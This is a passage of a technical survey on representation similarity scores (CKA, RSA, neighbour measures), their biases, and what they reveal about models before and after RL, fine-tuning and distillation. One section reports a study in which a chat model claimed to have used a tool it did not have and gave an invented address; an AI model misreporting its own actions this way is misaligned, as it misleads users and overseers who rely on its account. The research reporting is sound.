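Kornblith and colleagues gave high-variance components more weight because networks trained from different random starts agree mainly in those components. A score that treated all components equally would hide this agreement. The weighting is useful for comparing the overall geometry of two models but poorly suited to studying one low-variance direction.

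Other scores are more sensitive to small components. Angular Procrustes similarity, which is 0.94 in the example, rotates one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and converts the remaining mismatch into an angle. Cloos and colleagues found, for one of their datasets, that a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse. For RSA, Spearman's rank correlation gives 0.87. When distances are tied, as some are here, Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's $\tau_A$, which gives 0.53. (Ties also lower its maximum, so an exact copy of the base model would score 0.8.) Both rank correlations are this sensitive only because the dataset is tiny and the four longer distances differ only because of safety. Reporting several scores is sensible, but an auditor would learn more from better-chosen inputs. Among the programming prompts alone, safety accounts for all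 the variation, so the second model, which has lost it, has two identical activations. The most direct check is to fit a probe for the property.

CKA can also fall when no information has been lost. Suppose the second model keeps the safety coordinate but makes it ten times larger, so that A becomes (10, 10). Every linear probe on the base has an exact equivalent on this model, yet CKA drops to 0.71. Amplifying the distinction lowered CKA by 0.29, whereas erasing it lowered CKA by only 0.00005. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that unequal scaling and duplicated features can lower raw CKA between networks that match once those differences are removed. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) cites work by Davari and colleagues in which moving a subset of the activations changed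 CKA almost arbitrarily without changing what the network did.

### Too few inputs for the number of dimensions

In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two unrelated sets of 200 random vectors, one per simulated input, with 8,192 dimensions each. Linear CKA between the two sets was 0.976.

In a space with that many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. Every dot product between two different inputs is small next to the dot product of an input with itself, so both tables consist mostly of a bright diagonal, and two such tables match well whatever the inputs were. Murphy and colleagues give an approximation for the score of unrelated random data, which for two models of the same width $d$ simplifies to

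$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d}{d + n + 1}$$

For $n = 200$ and $d = 8{,}192$, this is 0.976, as Tang and colleagues measured. A researcher would need about 78,000 prompts to bring it down to 0.05 at the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B.

The remedy is to leave out the diagonal. If $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the two tables of dot products with their diagonals set to zero, debiased CKA replaces the sum of products in step 3 with

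$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)} \left[ \text{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde L \mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2} \mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \tilde L \mathbf{1} \right]$$

and makes the same replacement in the denominator. The first term adds up the products off the diagonal, and the other two do the work of centring. On the random vectors, this reduced the score from 0.976 to 0.001. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that no estimator of CKA is entirely unbiased, so some error remains. They suggest a related squared distance that does have an unbiased estimator, at the price of losing the convenient scale from 0 to 1. Debiasing does nothing about high-variance components: in the four-prompt example the debiased score is 0.99996.

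This bias affects real activations less than random vectors, probably because most of the variance in real activations lies in a few directions. When Tang and colleagues compared unrelated language models on 200 prompts, debiasing lowered the average score only from 0.72 to 0.65.

Models with no common ancestor can still score high. Among seven pretrained models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, debiased CKA ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46. Training on similar text apparently makes models similar by this measure. One small Qwen base model scored slightly higher with an unrelated model than with its own chat version. A score of 0.7 between a base model and its descendant would therefore not be evidence that the descendant had kept anything specific to that base.

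### Baselines and the choice of layer

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proposes a baseline that works for any score. The researcher repeatedly shuffles one model's inputs, so that the two models' activations are no longer paired by prompt, and recomputes the score each time. If the original score is below a high percentile of the shuffled scores, it becomes 0. Otherwise it is rescaled so that a perfect match is still 1. Murphy and colleagues found that raw CKA between image networks and magnetic recordings of people's brain activity was as high with the images shuffled as with the images in the right order.

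The same procedure can correct for searching over layers. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers between them, and the best of 1,024 scores will be above average even if the models have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues therefore also take the maximum in every shuffled run and compare the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. After both corrections, most of the convergence that earlier work had found with CKA disappeared, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained.

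Neighbour scores have a low chance level, $k/(n-1)$, which is about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs. But the scores also depend on how many items are searched, beyond this effect on chance level. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison of image and text models, searching up to a million items for neighbours instead of 1,024, and the trend towards convergence weakened. This is probably because neighbours in a larger collection are closer together, so the models' representations must match in finer detail to produce the same neighbours.

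Shuffling tests whether two models are related at all, and a base model and its chat version are already known to be. For such pairs, a more demanding test is a comparison with an unrelated model of similar size, run on the same prompts.

### Pooling and text length

A prompt has one activation per token, but most comparisons need one vector per prompt, so researchers commonly take the last token's activation or average over all tokens. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) showed that averaging makes cosine similarity depend on text length. Activations in a language model tend to share a large common component $\mu$. Averaging over $n$ tokens leaves $\mu$ intact and shrinks everything else by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, so the averages for any two long texts point in nearly the same direction.

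One of their simulations used random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, a common component $\mu$ of length 10 and noise of variance 1 in each dimension. With those values, their formula gives an expected cosine of 0.20 between averages of 10 tokens, 0.71 for 100 tokens and 0.96 for 1,000, though the vectors share only $\mu$.

They then tested four code models on 164 programming problems, each with solutions in four languages. Earlier work had reported that such models represent other languages in a Python-like way. The ratio of the solutions' lengths alone explained 52% to 75% of the variation in this apparent closeness to Python. These tests compared texts within one model, but the same arithmetic affects a per-input cosine between two related models. As prompts get longer, the score depends more on how similar the models' common components are and less on the prompt.

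Mitra and Kumar recommend computing CKA on individual matched tokens, and their code-model results are reasonable evidence that this score barely depends on length. Their result for Mistral-7B on English and French sentences is weaker evidence, because CKA there averaged 0.9997, and a score so close to the maximum of 1 can hardly vary with anything. Some of those sentence pairs may have had as few as three matched tokens. By the formula above, three matched pairs of unrelated random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.999, so the high average is also poor evidence that the model represents the two languages alike.

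Using a single token doesn't remove the effect of length either. In CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, Mitra and Kumar found that length explained 21% of the variation in similarity when they used the final token, and under 1% when they averaged across tokens. A researcher can check for the effect in any dataset by comparing prompts of equal length or by plotting the similarity score against length.

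### Reading a reported score

Before relying on a published CKA or RSA value, a reader should look for six details:

- the inputs, and in particular whether they differ in the property of interest or mostly in topic and style;
- the token position, and the range of text lengths if the researchers averaged over tokens;
- the layer, and whether the researchers fixed it in advance or reported the best of many;
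- the number of inputs next to the width of the model (200 prompts for 4,096 dimensions is too few for raw CKA);
- whether the score is debiased, which the name "CKA" leaves open;
- the score that shuffled inputs and an unrelated model get on the same prompts.

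## Similarity scores before and after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Studies that compare a model's activations on the same text before and after training usually find that reasoning RL changes them much less than SFT or further pretraining does. One experiment found this difference with comparable learning rates, but in the experiment with the most striking difference, the learning rate for RL was 100 times lower. Nearly all the high similarity scores come from ordinary text or mathematics problems, and the one study that tested prompts about tools found much lower scores.

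### Near-perfect scores after RL

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reported the highest scores. The study used three base models with about 8 billion weights each: Granite-3.3, Llama-3.1 and Nemotron-H. Nemotron-H is a hybrid in which Mamba layers, which carry forward a running summary of the text, replace most attention layers. Each model first went through mid-training, an extra phase of next-token prediction, on about 27 billion tokens of web text, chats and worked solutions in mathematics, code and science. The models then went through reasoning RL with GRPO.

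They then ran the same texts through the checkpoints before and after RL, averaged each layer's activations over the tokens, and computed linear CKA. They used 200 texts each from Wikipedia, the web collection C4, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table gives the lowest CKA score at any layer and the pass rate on 200 MATH-500 problems held out from training.

| Model | CKA, Wikipedia | CKA, C4 | CKA, GSM8K | Pass rate before RL | Pass rate after RL |
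|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9993 | 61.6% | 83.0% |

RL alone raised the pass rates of Llama and Nemotron-H by more than 21 points while CKA stayed above 0.999, although the paper's summary gives the more cautious figure of "above 0.998". Behaviour can therefore change a lot even when CKA stays close to 1.

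These tests cut responses off at 7,680 tokens, however, so part of the 21-point gain may come from finishing answers in time rather than from better mathematics. On the full benchmark, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the mid-trained Llama already scored about 73%, and RL raised that only to between 77% and 79%. Mid-trained models sometimes fell into repetitive loops, and the RL reward penalised repetition. Finishing answers reliably is still a significant change for someone auditing the model's behaviour.

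CKA could easily miss such a change. Runwal and colleagues scored texts they supplied rather than the models' own reasoning, where small shifts in next-token probabilities can add up to a different answer after a thousand tokens. Averaging over tokens also dilutes any change at a few decisive positions, such as the point where a model stops writing. And because CKA weights high-variance directions so heavily, the score can be 0.9997 even if a direction with 1.7% of the dominant direction's variance is completely lost.

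Too few inputs can inflate raw CKA, and Runwal and colleagues don't mention debiasing. They computed the scores on 100 texts at a time. With that few texts, unrelated random vectors of width 4,096 would score about 0.976. But this bias can't be the main reason for the near-perfect scores, because mid-training gave much lower scores with the same method. Nemotron-H fell to about 0.41 at one late layer on GSM8K. Granite changed most at its final layer, with a CKA of about 0.63 on GSM8K and 0.89 on Wikipedia. Llama changed most on web text, where its CKA fell to about 0.71.

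The weights showed the same contrast. Mid-training changed about 91% of Granite's weights by more than 1%, while RL changed about 4% by that much. The figures for Nemotron-H were 97% and 6.5%. Yet the size of the weight change did not reliably indicate what the model had learned. When Runwal and colleagues applied RL directly to Granite's base model, the weights changed about as much as they did after mid-training, but scores on the AIME competition stayed near zero.

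### RL and SFT at the same accuracy

Mid-training and RL had different purposes and used very different amounts of data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) came closer by training one small chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with either GRPO or SFT on the same prompts. The tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Shenfeld and colleagues then picked RL and SFT models with similar accuracy on the new task and compared each model's representations with the starting model's on random, unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. Similarity measured by CKNNA, the nearest-neighbour variant of CKA, was 0.94 for RL and 0.56 for SFT.

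The RL runs in this experiment used learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, which overlapped with the range of 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ used for supervised fine-tuning. The RL runs also had no penalty for drifting from the starting model. So RL can preserve representations without a tiny learning rate or an explicit penalty.

The two numbers are still hard to interpret. Shenfeld and colleagues don't give the layer, task, number of neighbours or learning rates for the models they scored. They also report no score for an unrelated model, so 0.56 could be well above what two unrelated models would get, or close to it. Their SFT data came from stronger models, with DeepSeek-R1 writing the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry answers. This is trace distillation, and SFT on text closer to the model's own might change its representations less.

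*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast using a different measure. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded the RL version only for correct answers, and trained two SFT versions to imitate correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B. One SFT version used solutions generated with Qwen3-32B's long "thinking" mode on, and the other used solutions generated with it off.

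Their measure, PCA shift, uses the two directions along which a layer's activations vary most. They average the positions of the inputs along those directions, average again over layers, and measure the distance from the base model's result. The last column of the table is the average score on four benchmarks that need little reasoning, such as conversational questions and instruction following.

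| Model | Shift, mathematics | Shift, other reasoning | Shift, non-reasoning | Non-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | – | – | – | 45.7% |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2% |
| SFT, thinking on | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1% |
| SFT, thinking off | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0% |

PCA shift measures only how the average activation moved, which CKA ignores. RL changes the representations less than fine-tuning does on both kinds of measure, and this agreement is informative because the two capture mostly different changes. But PCA shift has no fixed scale, so a value of 8.5 means little outside this table.

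In the non-reasoning results, too, the size of the shift is only loosely related to the change in behaviour. RL and SFT with thinking moved the average almost equally far, but RL raised the benchmark score by 7.5 points, while SFT with thinking cut it by more than half. SFT without thinking moved the average three times as far but lowered the score less.

Shenfeld and colleagues had the same problem in a small image experiment when they tried to predict how much of an earlier task a network would forget. The size of the change in its activations explained only about half of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence between its old and new outputs on the new task explained 96%.

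### Training on a model's own responses

The leading explanation for the contrast is that RL is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on responses it has just written. GRPO can therefore only reinforce solutions the model already produces some of the time, whereas SFT can train it on solutions it would almost never have written.

Suppose a model solves an equation correctly by factoring 45% of the time, correctly by the quadratic formula 5% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the rest in proportion, the model factors 90% of the time and uses the formula 10% of the time. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original, averaged under the new distribution, is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A student that perfectly copies a teacher who always uses the formula correctly is also always right, but its KL divergence from the original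 is $\log 20 \approx 3.0$.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that the first outcome is the closest to the starting distribution of all those that are always correct:

$$q^* = \arg\min_q D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) \quad \text{such that } q \text{ gives only correct answers}$$

Here $p$ is the model's original distribution. Under idealised conditions, training with a right-or-wrong reward provably converges to the closest achievable solution. Neural networks don't generally satisfy those conditions, so the theorem suggests why RL stays close but doesn't guarantee that it will.

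RL also differs from SFT by training on wrong answers, which it makes less likely. To separate this from the effect of on-policy data, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. GRPO and a simpler method that trained only on the model's own correct responses both reached a given accuracy with a small KL divergence. The divergence was larger for SFT and for SimPO, a preference method trained on correct and incorrect responses from other models. It therefore depended on whether the training responses came from the model itself, while using wrong answers made little difference.

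On this account, SFT is not inherently disruptive. In the image experiment, a network was correct if it answered with any digit of the same parity (odd or even) as the one shown. Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a network on the correct labels they calculated to be closest to its original predictions, and it forgot even less than the one trained with RL. In another run, a network trained with SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched that network's balance between learning and forgetting.

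Huan and colleagues found that, as expected, RL changed the outputs of their 14-billion-weight models less than SFT did. On an instruction-following benchmark, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT without thinking. A small KL divergence is better evidence of similar representations when the models started from the same weights, but it doesn't guarantee them.

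In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how the source of the training text affects representations. They trained reasoning models to recover from errors planted in their reasoning, using GRPO combined with imitation of short repairs. In one version the model wrote the repairs itself, and in the other GPT-5 wrote them. The GPT-5 repairs caused a larger PCA shift on questions unrelated to the training, and accuracy on them fell further. Both versions used RL, so the difference came from the repairs. This is fairly good evidence for the on-policy explanation, although it is subject to the weaknesses of PCA shift as a measure.

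RL's tendency to reinforce existing solutions may also limit what a model learns. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) compares Tülu 3.1, a chat model built from Llama-3.1-8B, before and after its final stage of RL. On a set of competition problems, the RL-trained model was more likely to solve a problem within 16 attempts, but the earlier model did better when given 256. RL seems to have concentrated probability on solutions that were already fairly likely, making rarer ones less likely.

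### Sparse updates and learning rates

Another proposed reason is that RL changes few weights. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) argued that RL updates are sparse while SFT updates are dense. Roughly 5% of weights changed in Runwal and colleagues' models, which seems consistent with this. If most weights stay the same, the network's activations should stay similar too.

Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity in their own runs to rounding. Many developers train in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.02 leaves it unchanged. When they repeated the training in the more precise float32 format, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared, showing that RL's updates were small but spread across the network.

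The learning rate probably explains much of the sparsity in Runwal and colleagues' experiment. In both stages they used the AdamW optimiser, which moves a weight by roughly the learning rate or less at each step. The learning rate for RL started at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and declined over 1,000 steps, so a weight could move by about 0.00025 in total if every step pushed it in the same direction. That is 1.25% of a weight of 0.02, and in practice many steps cancel out. Few weights of that size could therefore have crossed the 1% threshold, whatever the training signal. Mid-training ran for 25,000 steps from a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, enough in principle to move the same weight by dozens of times its own size.

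The same settings predict the overall distance fairly well. If successive steps pointed in unrelated directions, the distance from the start would grow with the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. By this estimate, mid-training should have moved the weights about $100 \times \sqrt{25} = 500$ times as far as RL did. The measured ratios were about 580 for Granite and 370 for Nemotron-H. This calculation is rough, and RL also had a penalty for drifting from a reference model, but the contrast between mid-training and RL is not good evidence that RL inherently changes the weights less.

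Comparable learning rates may shrink the contrast, but they don't remove it altogether, given the gap between 0.94 and 0.56 in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment. A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would give RL and SFT the same learning rate and number of updates, then score both models at several points during training.

The effect of longer training is even less clear. Most of the weight change in Runwal and colleagues' RL runs came in the first 200 to 400 steps, but this may not mean that the model had settled, because the learning rate was falling throughout. If it fell to zero, the first 400 steps accounted for about 64% of the learning rate summed over the whole run. The share of weights that had changed by more than 1% was also still growing, from about 1.5% at step 20 to between 5% and 6% at step 960. A score of 0.999 after 1,000 steps of cautious training is therefore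 weak evidence about a model like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained for about ten times as many steps.

### Lower scores on prompts about tools

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) studies tool hallucination, in which a model uses a tool it doesn't have or misuses an irrelevant one. In one test, a user asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find a restaurant's address with a named tool, though the model had no tools. The model claimed to have used the tool and gave an invented address in "Foodville, USA".

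After training with GRPO on GSM8K, which involves no tools, this model improved at mathematics, but its rate of tool hallucination also rose. CKA between the trained model's activations and those of the original stayed above 0.9 at every layer on mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on the tool prompts.

A second model, trained with RL to reason about and call tools, had a hallucination rate of 90.2% when no tool was available, compared with 34.8% for the original. Its CKA results were less clear than the first model's. In one analysis, similarity to the original on tool prompts fell smoothly with depth. In another, it dropped sharply to between 0.86 and 0.88 in the first few layers on both tool prompts and mathematics problems, so the changes were not confined to the domain where hallucination rose. Yin and colleagues don't explain why the two patterns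 differ.

These results may not conflict with scores above 0.999, because the studies barely overlap. Runwal and colleagues did not test tool prompts. On GSM8K, which both studies used, "above 0.9" is compatible with 0.9996. Shenfeld and colleagues trained some models on tool use but measured similarity only on Wikipedia paragraphs.

Tool prompts may also make CKA more sensitive. Many of Yin and colleagues' prompts share the same long instructions or a nearly identical opening, so they vary much less than random Wikipedia articles do. As in the earlier example with only programming prompts, a change of the same size then affects the score more. The same underlying change could therefore produce a low score on narrow inputs and a high score on varied ones.

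The two studies also started from different kinds of models. Runwal and colleagues measured RL's effect on models that had just been trained on 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code and science, including long reasoning traces, so the models had little left to learn from RL about the form of a good answer. Yin and colleagues started from a general chat model and trained it on one narrow kind of problem. Neither study measured similarity before and after applying RL directly to a base model, which would have been the most informative case.

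Bias in CKA raises scores, so it can't have produced the low tool scores. Smaller input sets get a larger boost, so the bias might have widened the gap between the two domains if the mathematics set was smaller than the tool set. Yin and colleagues don't report the number of inputs, how they combined the tokens, or any debiasing. They also don't report a learning rate, so readers can't tell whether their training was simply more aggressive.

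The difference in inputs is the best supported of these explanations, because Yin and colleagues found the gap within a single model. Training settings cannot explain that gap, although they could affect how far both scores fell.

The drop in CKA is less clearly related to hallucination. Yin and colleagues trained another version of the tool-calling model without asking it to reason first, and its hallucination rate rose only to 41.4%. They did not report CKA for that version. If it fell just as far on tool prompts, the drop would be a poor explanation for the hallucinations.

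### Preference-trained models

Most of the scores above concern reasoning RL. There seem to be very few published CKA or RSA scores comparing a model trained with RLHF or DPO to its own base. This is surprising, because Tülu and Olmo have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training.

Most studies that use these checkpoints measure something other than the similarity between them. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* follows Tülu 3.1 through SFT, DPO and RL using RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions a model's activations effectively use, but two models could use the same number of dimensions in completely different ways. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compares Olmo's base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints with human representations, but two checkpoints could be equally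 close to those and still be far from each other.

*Represented but misread* (2026) is closer to the auditor's question. It compares the base versions of several models, including Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, with their later checkpoints, including an Olmo 3 RL-Zero model. It argues that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. That would fit Runwal and colleagues' experiment, where representations stayed stable while answers changed, but it is not the same as claiming that representations stay the same.

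Two comparisons tentatively suggest that a full post-training pipeline changes a model more than a short run of reasoning RL does. Tang and colleagues found that a small Qwen base model resembled an unrelated model slightly more than it resembled its own chat version. Huan and colleagues measured Alibaba's released Qwen3-14B with its thinking mode off and found a PCA shift from the base of 40.4 on mathematics and 129.8 on non-reasoning tasks, larger than for any of the models they trained themselves. Neither comparison separates the effect of preference training from that of SFT.

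## Similarity scores between distilled students and their teachers

A student and its teacher usually differ in both width and depth. CKA and RSA can handle different widths, but researchers still have to choose which student layer to compare with which teacher layer. For one small student, that choice changes the late-layer score from 0.31 to 0.79. Few studies measure similarity both before and after distillation, so it is hard to tell how much of a given score is due to distillation.

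### Choosing which layers to compare

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared two small models from 2019, GPT-2 (12 layers, 124 million weights) and its student DistilGPT-2 (six layers, 82 million weights). The researchers computed debiased CKA on 1,000 short children's stories, averaging activations over tokens, and matched the layers in two ways. Matching by index pairs the student's sixth layer with GPT-2's sixth. Matching by relative depth pairs it with GPT-2's twelfth, because both are last.

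| Student layers | CKA, matched by relative depth | CKA, matched by index |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Middle | 0.967 | 0.908 |
| Late | 0.790 | 0.314 |

Matching layers by relative depth makes more sense here, since both models use their last layer to predict the next token. But it also inflates this pair's similarity scores. DistilGPT-2 started with copies of every other GPT-2 layer and was then trained on text and on GPT-2's probabilities, so matching by relative depth compares each student layer with roughly the layer that supplied its starting weights. The R1-Distill models did not start from R1's weights.

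Faumi and Sumanathilaka also used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. With layers matched by relative depth, the student predicted the next token better than GPT-2 at every layer except the last, by up to 7 percentage points. The student gets to a usable prediction earlier in its stack, even where CKA is high. They describe the student as worse at every layer in the index-matched comparison, but they also report ratios of student to teacher accuracy as high as 3.95, which would make the student better. The ratios are more plausible, since the student's fifth layer is almost its last and GPT-2's fifth is less than halfway through.

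Two tests of specific skills had very different results. In the first, the model completes sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to". GPT-2 ranked the right name above the other 94.8% of the time and the student did so 35.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two names. In the second, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The student put 75% of its probability on valid years, compared with GPT-2's 85.5%. The late-layer CKA of 0.79 did not indicate which skill the student would retain.

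Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that the student rebuilt GPT-2's year-comparison mechanism in an earlier layer. Their evidence is that an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in the student's fifth layer has nearly the same attention pattern as one in GPT-2's tenth, with a correlation of 0.945. But their own depth matching pairs these two layers, and the two heads have the same index within their layers. The student may have inherited the head when the developers copied GPT-2's layers.

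Researchers can also use CKA to choose the pairs, by matching each student layer with the teacher layer it most resembles. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LastOPD*, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base (28 layers) as the student and Qwen3-4B (36 layers) as the teacher. Before any training, pairs of middle layers had an average CKA of 0.98, and the scores differed little between candidates. The teacher's layer 6 was the best match for every one of the student's first 15 layers. At that point the student scored 24.5% on MATH-500 and the teacher 82.9%, so the high similarity did not mean similar ability.

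Much of the similarity came from a few "massive" dimensions, whose activations are dozens of times the typical size. These dimensions dominate a score that weights directions by variance. Removing the top 1% of dimensions from each model brought the best-matching layers closer to the same relative depth, but the similarity between the last layers was then only 0.38.

Layers at the same relative depth can also do different work. When the models added three numbers, a linear probe could read the sum of the first two from the teacher's layer 9 with 94% accuracy. But on similar arithmetic, a tool like the logit lens could read nothing from the teacher until its last two layers, while the student's answer became readable gradually. No single rule for matching layers suits every pair of models, so the full grid of layer pairs is more informative than one column of scores.

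### R1's students compared with one another

In *Latent-MOPD* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the student and its six teachers all have 28 layers, so the researchers did not have to match different depths. The student is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Three teachers are RL-tuned models of the same size and lineage, and the other three have 7 billion weights. The researchers ran the student's responses to 192 prompts through every model and computed CKA on 24,568 individual tokens.

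The three same-size teachers closely resembled the student. Their CKA with the student averaged 0.987 to 0.992 over the first 25 layers and fell to between 0.886 and 0.930 at the last layer. With the 7B teachers, CKA dropped to about 0.12 at layer 13, was high again by layer 21, and ended between 0.54 and 0.64. Unrelated random vectors of these widths would score about 0.09 on this many tokens, so 0.12 is close to no agreement. Removing the most active 1% of dimensions raised the low point to between 0.43 and 0.45, so those dimensions account for only part of the dip.

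Fang and colleagues call the 7B teachers "cross-family", but one of them is R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the other two are RL-tuned versions of it. All seven models therefore derive from R1's students, and the 1.5B and 7B students were trained on the same 800,000 samples. If that training had moved both students' internal geometry towards R1's, their middle layers should resemble each other, but at layer 13 they barely do. This is only indirect evidence against such an effect, because layer 13 of one model might correspond to a different layer of the other. Fang and colleagues also give no scores for the two Qwen base models, which would show whether distillation made the models more similar.

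There seems to be no published comparison of R1's activations with those of an R1-Distill model. CKA could compare them without a shared vocabulary if each prompt contributed one vector, such as the activation at its last token. Unrelated language models can score 0.6 to 0.8, so a high score would be informative only if the student scored higher against R1 than its own starting model does. *DeepSeek-R1* gives initial learning rates between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the students' fine-tuning. These are 40 to 200 times the rate in the RL runs that left CKA above 0.999, so the students' activations may have changed substantially without becoming more like R1's.

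### Whether distillation brings the internals closer

*Latent-MOPD* reports CKA scores only from before distillation. It also tracks the mismatch between the student's and teachers' activations in the last three layers, which the first part of training directly reduced. With the same-size teachers, the mismatch fell to 30–39% of its initial value after ten updates per teacher. Training then switched to matching only the teachers' token probabilities, and the mismatch fell further, to 13–19% of its initial value. Matching outputs may therefore bring the last layers closer together in models that are already similar. But Fang and colleagues measured the mismatch on the student's latest responses, so changes in the text could explain some of the fall.

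*LastOPD* comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. With the massive dimensions removed, the similarity between the last layers of the 1.7B student and the 4B teacher was 0.38 before training and 0.570 after training on the teacher's token probabilities. The increase is substantial if both measurements used the same kind of text, which the paper doesn't make clear. It also concerns only the last layer, where outputs and representations are most likely to be linked.

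*OWLET* (2026) found less convergence in a video-language model. The student and teacher started as identical copies but received different inputs. Training the student on the teacher's outputs reduced the KL divergence between their next-token predictions, but the similarity structure of their hidden states still differed. Two models can have a small KL divergence between their predictions without having the same geometry in their hidden states.

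A better control is a student that never sees the teacher's probabilities. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained pairs of students that differed only in whether they learned from a teacher's probabilities or from labels, which in language modelling are the actual next tokens. In image classification, distillation raised the student's CKA with the teacher. In language modelling, the distilled students often had a lower CKA with the teacher than the students trained on labels, even though they predicted text better when they had less data than the teacher. These were small models trained on books, but the result suggests that learning from a teacher does not necessarily make a language model resemble it internally.

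### Whether closer internals bring better performance

Some methods train the student on the teacher's activations as well as its outputs. Because the two models' activations differ in width, most of these methods also train a linear map, called a projector, to translate the student's activations into the teacher's space. In *RAPID*, Swift and Psounis (2026) replaced the projector with a fixed random projection that shrinks the teacher's activations to the student's width. They distilled a 4B Gemma 3 model into a 270M one and a 3B Qwen2.5 model into a 0.5B one. They measured each student's similarity to its teacher on the final tokens of 500 GSM8K problems, averaging over the layer pairs used in training.

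| Models | Projector | CKA | RSA | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Learned | 0.379 | 0.475 | 26.4% |
| Gemma 3 | Random | 0.374 | 0.506 | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | Learned | 0.896 | 0.852 | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | Random | 0.894 | 0.845 | 31.1% |

The random projection gave the Gemma student a somewhat higher RSA score but no clear gain on the benchmarks. However, these benchmarks could hardly have shown one. Two of the four, MMLU and GPQA, have four answer options per question, and most of the students' scores on them were close to the 25% expected from guessing. Swift and Psounis also used activation matching for every student they trained, so their results cannot show whether it raised similarity or performance. They don't mention debiasing CKA, although 500 prompts are few for models at least 640 dimensions wide.

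*LastOPD* includes the missing control by training all its students on the same prompts for the same number of steps, though with only one run per method. Matching the 4B teacher's activations at every layer, with no training on its outputs, raised the student's MATH-500 score from 25% to 46% in ten steps. The score then fell to 11%, while the cosine similarity that the training targeted rose from 0.97 to 0.98. After the drop, the student still wrote in the teacher's style but made arithmetic errors. For example, when asked for the greatest common divisor of 128 and 144, it set out the standard algorithm neatly but gave 1 as the result of dividing 128 by 16.

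The cosine similarity between student and teacher is a weak measure of closeness because the massive dimensions inflate it. At the first step of training, removing those dimensions lowered the similarity from 0.88 to 0.29. But removing them from the training objective made the final score worse, and pairing layers by CKA didn't prevent the collapse either. Adding the teacher's token probabilities prevented the collapse and gave a final score of 53.7%, about the same as the 53.4% from token probabilities alone.

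The method that Yang, Fang and colleagues recommend matches only the last layer and phases out the matching over the first ten steps. The student trained this way scored 59.0%, higher than the student trained on token probabilities alone, but its last-layer CKA with the teacher was slightly lower, at 0.546 compared with 0.570.

Matching activations worked better when the two models were already similar. With R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the student and an RL-tuned descendant of it as the teacher, CKA between layers at the same depth was 0.983 before training. Matching activations alone raised the student's MATH-500 score from 83.7% to 87.2%, while matching token probabilities alone raised it to 86.0%.

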